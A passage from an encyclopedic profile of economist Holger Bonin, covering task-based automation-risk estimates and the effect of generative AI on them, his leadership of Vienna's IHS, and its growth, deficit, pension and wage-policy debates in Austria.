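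Gregory and Zierahn continued the work with Melanie Arntz of ZEW. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, extended the method to other countries, with results from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Germany. A year later Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of differences between workers. They applied the same model to American workers twice, once with the typical tasks of each occupation and once with each worker's own tasks:

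| Method | US employees above 70% |
|---|---:|
| Frey and Osborne's occupation-based estimate | 47% |
| Task-based model with each occupation's typical tasks | 38% |
| Task-based model with each worker's own tasks | 9% |

In *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (2020), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn concluded that data and method explain only a small part of the gap. This is a strong reply, since a model that always produced low figures could not have produced 38%. But they defined typical tasks by the median, which complicates the comparison. If one of three clerks teaches, another gives presentations and the third plans rotas, the median clerk does none of these things and so looks easier to replace than any of the real ones. The 38% may therefore be too high a starting point. The comparison also does not show that a few hours of teaching would protect a clerk whose other work a machine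 could do.

Kropp and Dengler (2019) pointed out in *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany* that even the 12% depends on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Dengler and her colleague Britta Matthes produced a separate measure for Germany without relying on the Oxford experts. They had three coders check about 8,000 tasks from a German database of occupations and decide whether computers or computer-controlled machines could already do them. In 2013 about 15% of employees worked in occupations where more than 70% of the tasks were replaceable, and by 2016 about 25% did. Arntz and colleagues cited the 15% as support for their own moderate estimates, but the two methods measure different things, and the rapid rise is a reason not to treat any such number as permanent.

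### Technical potential and job loss

Bonin and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading either figure as a forecast of unemployment. According to ZEW's abstract of the report, it is untenable to conclude that almost half of all employees could lose their work. Frey and Osborne had said that they were not estimating the effect on total employment, although they described jobs as "at risk".

A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a worker, or the firm may lack people who can operate it. German metalworking firms, for example, did not widely adopt computer-controlled machine tools until the official training rules for apprentices covered them. Workers can also move to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs. Arntz and colleagues give the example of bank clerks, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because banks had clerks look after business customers.

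New technology can also create jobs elsewhere, either in the firms that build the machines or by lowering prices and so raising demand. Bonin and colleagues cited a study of 17 countries in which industries that used more robots had higher productivity and wages without a fall in hours worked. They thought large losses of total employment unlikely as long as workers continued to adapt, and recommended training, especially for low-skilled workers, who faced the most pressure but took part in training least. They were less careful in their conclusion, where they wrote that automation affected only 12% of employees, which is easily misread in the way they had warned against.

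### The estimates after generative AI

Both the 42% and the 12% are now out of date, because they rest on expert judgements from before generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, music and computer code. Frey and Osborne did not expect machines to replace highly creative occupations within the next few decades, or work that depends on recognising emotions and responding to them intelligently. Their examples of creative work included rhymes, musical compositions and scientific theorems. Bonin and colleagues criticised the experts for overestimating technology and suspected that the list of tasks that are hard to automate was too short, but the experts underestimated what technology could do in writing, programming and mathematics.

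This affects the differences between workers even more than the totals. In the 2015 equation, writing articles, using programming languages and doing advanced mathematics each lowered a worker's automation probability. AI systems now do all three, so the low figure for people with doctorates is no longer a reliable indication of whose work machines can do.

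## Leading the IHS in Vienna since 2023

Bonin became scientific director of the IHS on 1 July 2023, succeeding Klaus Neusser, a retired professor who had led the institute on an interim basis. The IHS had announced that its board of trustees had decided to negotiate with Bonin, and the two sides reached agreement in February 2023. He took office alongside the secretary general, Julia Studencki, and wanted to strengthen several subjects at the institute, including AI.

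### The programme of 2023

When the IHS presented him to the press in March 2023, Bonin promised gradual change. The existing research groups would continue, connected by four themes: decarbonisation, digitalisation and AI, demography, and polarisation. He wanted to give researchers more room for excellent work and form alliances with strong partners in Austria and abroad. He also planned to recruit talented young people and prepare them for careers inside or outside academia.

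In February he had told the IHS (2023) that he would press for access to data held by public authorities. Much of his research, including his study of German dismissal law, depended on such data.

The IHS now has a doctoral college and two junior research groups, one on digitalisation and social transformation and the other on the demand for skills during structural change. It also runs the Austrian part of the European Social Survey, which provides data on political and social attitudes for research on polarisation. But Bonin set no targets or dates in 2023 and planned to continue much of the institute's existing work, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to him.

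### How the IHS forecasts growth

Much of Bonin's public role as director comes from the institute's forecasts. The IHS publishes a forecast every quarter and a five-year medium-term forecast once a year. Helmut Hofer heads the forecasting team, and Bonin co-writes the forecasts. They cover what will probably happen under the budget measures already known. At press conferences Bonin also says what the government should change, which takes political judgement as well as statistics. He often criticises the finance ministry's budget, although the ministry pays part of the institute's basic subsidy.

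On 16 July 2026 Bonin, Ertl and colleagues (2026), in *Export stützt verhaltenes Wachstum*, forecast average growth of 1.0% a year from 2026 to 2030. The average for the previous five years was 1.9%, but that period included the recovery from the pandemic. They started from potential output, which is what the economy can produce when it uses labour and capital at normal rates. It grows at approximately

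$$g_Y\approx\alpha g_L+(1-\alpha)g_K+g_A$$

Here $g_L$ is the growth of hours worked, $g_K$ the growth of the capital stock, and $g_A$ total factor productivity, the growth that neither more work nor more capital explains. The weight of labour, $\alpha$, is usually about two thirds. The IHS expects hours to grow by just under 0.6% a year, capital by 0.9% and productivity by 0.1%. With that weight, the three contribute roughly 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, which add up to the institute's estimate of 0.8%. In 2025 the economy produced about 1% less than its potential. Making up this shortfall over five years adds 0.2 points a year, which gives the 1.0%.

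Ageing limits the supply of labour. The population aged 15 to 74 will grow by about 88,000 by 2030, but without immigration it would shrink by about 92,000. Productivity has grown by only 0.2% a year since 2011 and not at all since 2023.

Bonin and his co-authors wrote that growth prospects might improve if firms invested more in using AI. If AI raised productivity growth from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, for example, potential output would grow by 1.3% instead of 0.8%. The condition that firms invest fits Bonin's 2015 automation study, which distinguished between what machines can do and what firms use them for. Bonin and his co-authors expect employment to grow by 0.6% a year and unemployment to fall from 7.5% to 6.4% by 2030. But their summary of the risks mentions AI only as a possible gain and leaves out the possibility that it will replace workers, a notable omission given how quickly AI systems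 are improving.

Baumgartner, Fink and colleagues (2026) at WIFO reached almost the same growth figure in *Mittelfristiges Wirtschaftswachstum bleibt aufgrund anhaltender struktureller Schwächen verhalten*, expecting 1.1% a year until 2031. This is only modest support for the IHS figure, because both institutes assume that the economy returns to its potential and that ageing limits the supply of labour. Their forecasts can also miss by a wide margin. In July 2025 the IHS's *Kurzfassung der Prognose der österreichischen Wirtschaft 2025–2029* (2025) put growth for that year at 0.1%, but the economy grew by 0.6%. The July 2026 forecast depended on energy prices falling after the war in Iran, but by October the IHS wrote of "persistently high inflation".

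### The deficit target

EU rules limit a government's deficit to 3% of GDP. Austria exceeds the limit and is in the EU's deficit procedure, as Kronen Zeitung's *IHS* (2026) reported. According to Bonin and his co-authors, the deficit fell from 4.6% to 4.2% of GDP in 2025. They expected it to fall to 3.6% in 2028 and then hardly change until 2030. They wrote that Austria would need stronger reforms to get below 3%, above all in health care and pensions, where ageing will keep pushing up spending beyond 2030.

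The outlook had improved since the spring, when the IHS (2026) expected deficits of 4.2% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. *Exports support moderate growth* (IHS, 2026), the English summary of the July forecast, gives an average deficit of 3.7% for 2026 to 2030, which implies about 3.9% for the first two years. The lower house of parliament had just passed a budget for 2027 and 2028, which probably explains part of the improvement.

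Like the sustainability gap, the IHS forecast shows where present policy leads, and the government can still change that policy. The forecast is therefore more conditional than the headline of Leadersnet's *Top-Ökonom sieht Defizitziel der Regierung außer Reichweite* (2026), which says the government's deficit target is out of reach. According to Kurier's *IHS-Prognose* (2026), Bonin told reporters that the latest reforms were not enough. He compared them to a draw, which is no use to a team that wants to be champion, and urged the government to go into extra time.

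He also said that nobody knew what effect the parcel tax would have, and that savings on the railways' expansion plans merely pushed costs into the future. He approved of raising unemployment insurance contributions for low earners because this could lead people to work more. A likely reason is that reduced contributions reward people for keeping their earnings, and therefore their hours, low.

Bonin and his co-authors also expected further cuts to slow growth, at least in the short run, which would reduce tax revenue and offset part of the savings.

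Finance minister Markus Marterbauer, a Social Democrat, defended the government's record in November without replying to Bonin directly. According to APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026), he said the budget was on course and called the coalition a "reform government". The deficit is falling, but this does not answer the IHS's point that it will get stuck at around 3.6%. Monika Köppl-Turyna, head of the research institute EcoAustria, was closer to Bonin's view. She did not think the government had yet achieved a major breakthrough, and she put the savings from later retirement at eight billion euros.

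Employers also wanted faster reform. The Federation of Austrian Industries (IV, 2026) said that even a deficit of 3% would only meet a European minimum requirement, and it called for reforms to pensions, health care and the federal system.

### Pensions

Bonin recommended Germany as a model because it had abandoned taboos and introduced a compulsory supplementary pension. The German government had also announced that it would link the retirement age to life expectancy, a plan IV (2026) welcomed in June. Bonin's 2001 case for cutting German state pensions depended on people saving voluntarily, a weakness that a compulsory supplementary pension would fix. But such a pension would do little to reduce the deficit by 2030, because people need decades to save enough to replace part of a state pension.

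Measures against early retirement could take effect sooner than a higher retirement age. On 25 October 2026 Bonin appeared on *Pressestunde*, an interview programme of the public broadcaster ORF, which had announced a discussion of how much of its economic future Austria could control (ORF, 2026). According to trend's *KV-Verhandlungen* (2026), he favoured a higher retirement age in the long term but said that early retirement needed more attention.

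WIFO's director, Gabriel Felbermayr, had put more weight on the statutory retirement age. On the same programme in September, he repeated his call to raise it to 67 and link it to life expectancy. The pensioners' association PVÖ (2026) replied that Austrians still retire well before the statutory age. This supports Bonin's emphasis, since raising the statutory age achieves little if people can still retire early by the same routes.

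The trade union federation, ÖGB (2026), rejected both of Bonin's demands. It pointed out that the government was already raising the minimum age for the corridor pension, a form of early retirement, from 62 to 63. Its managing director, Helene Schuberth, argued that a higher retirement age does not create a single job suitable for older people, and that those who cannot find work would be unemployed for longer. In the July forecast, Bonin and his co-authors expect more people under 65 to take part in the labour market, mainly because women's retirement age is rising to match men's. This does not settle the dispute, because participation includes unemployed people who are looking for work.

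The ÖGB also opposed replacing part of the state pension with invested savings, because individual workers would bear more of the risk. The FPÖ (2026), a far-right opposition party, called a higher retirement age a de facto pension cut for many people, especially those in physically demanding jobs. The government could make exceptions for such jobs, but each exception would reduce the money saved by raising the retirement age.

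Disagreement within the coalition helps explain why reform has been slow. In November, Heute's *Pensionskosten steigen* (2026) reported that federal pension subsidies would rise to 27.2 billion euros by 2031. Neos, a liberal party in the coalition, pressed for reforms, while the Social Democrat Korinna Schumann warned against quick savings.

### Labour shortages in a weak economy

Bonin also sees later retirement as one remedy for labour shortages. In 2026 he and Eduard Storm, a researcher at the IHS, published an article in *ifo Schnelldienst*, the journal of the ifo Institute in Munich, on why employers in a weak economy still cannot find skilled workers. According to the IHS (2026), they blamed a mismatch between sectors. Shrinking industries have too little work for their employees, while growing ones are badly short of staff.

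The July forecast is consistent with this. The IHS put structural unemployment, the part that remains even in normal economic conditions, at 5.2% in 2025. It expects actual unemployment, on the same international definition, to average 5.4% until 2030. If these estimates are right, an economic recovery alone will help few of the unemployed.

Bonin and Storm recommended targeted retraining and measures to bring more women, older people and migrants into work. Retraining deals with the mismatch directly, but additional workers relieve the shortages only if they have the scarce skills or can acquire them.

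They also thought that Austria and Germany could learn from each other. Austria shows that taxing spouses individually and restricting early retirement are both politically possible. Bonin's earlier research suggests that Germany might gain from taxing spouses individually, since joint taxation led wives in his model to work less. But Austria has taxed spouses individually for decades, whereas a German government would have to take away an advantage that couples now have.

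Austria, in turn, could learn from Germany about childcare that meets families' needs, a higher retirement age and more liberal immigration laws. Immigration is especially important because Austria's working-age population would shrink without it, according to IHS figures.

### Wages and the Benya formula

On *Pressestunde*, Bonin applied the same reasoning to retail wages. Employers and unions in the sector had just begun their annual negotiations, and the unions wanted a rise of 3.8%. He thought this was at the upper limit of what parts of the retail trade could afford.

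Since the 1970s, Austrian wage negotiators have started from the Benya formula, named after the union leader Anton Benya. It adds past inflation to part of the productivity growth of the whole economy. Bonin wanted them to pay more attention to productivity in each sector, which he said was falling in retail in the long run. For example, if prices rise by 3% and productivity rises by 1% in the whole economy but falls by 1% in retail, the usual formula gives a wage rise of 4% when productivity is counted in full. Using retail's own productivity instead gives 2%, which is a cut in real pay.

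He also objected that the formula relies on past inflation and therefore always reacts too late. The IHS expects inflation to fall from 3.0% in 2026 to 2.3% in 2027. A wage rise that makes up for 2026 would therefore raise real pay by about 0.7% in 2027, even without productivity growth. But the same delay costs workers money when inflation rises. Schuberth answered that recent settlements had to make up for massive losses of purchasing power. If negotiators switched to expected inflation just as price rises slowed, workers would not recover all of that loss.

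She added that unions and employers already negotiate by sector and that lower real wages would weaken consumer demand. The July forecast partly supports her point about demand. Bonin and his co-authors expected consumption to grow by only 0.5% in 2026 because budget cuts were holding down real incomes. They also linked Austria's loss of export markets to higher energy and labour costs. This is a good reason for wage restraint in industry but a much weaker one in retail, where most firms sell to customers in Austria.

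Bonin also criticised the government's rent cap and its fuel price brake. Schuberth replied that opponents of the brake had to explain why employees should bear the full cost of the crisis while oil companies kept their profit margins.

Asked whether wage policy should also protect social peace, Bonin said that permanently supporting unviable parts of the economy would not preserve it. He said the welfare state should instead help people move into occupations with a future, and mentioned the leisure industry as a source of new jobs. The FPÖ called his advice to retail workers cynical. His wage proposal partly works against his aim, because lower pay gives shop workers a reason to leave but also cuts costs for shops that would otherwise close, which slows the structural change he says Austria cannot resist.
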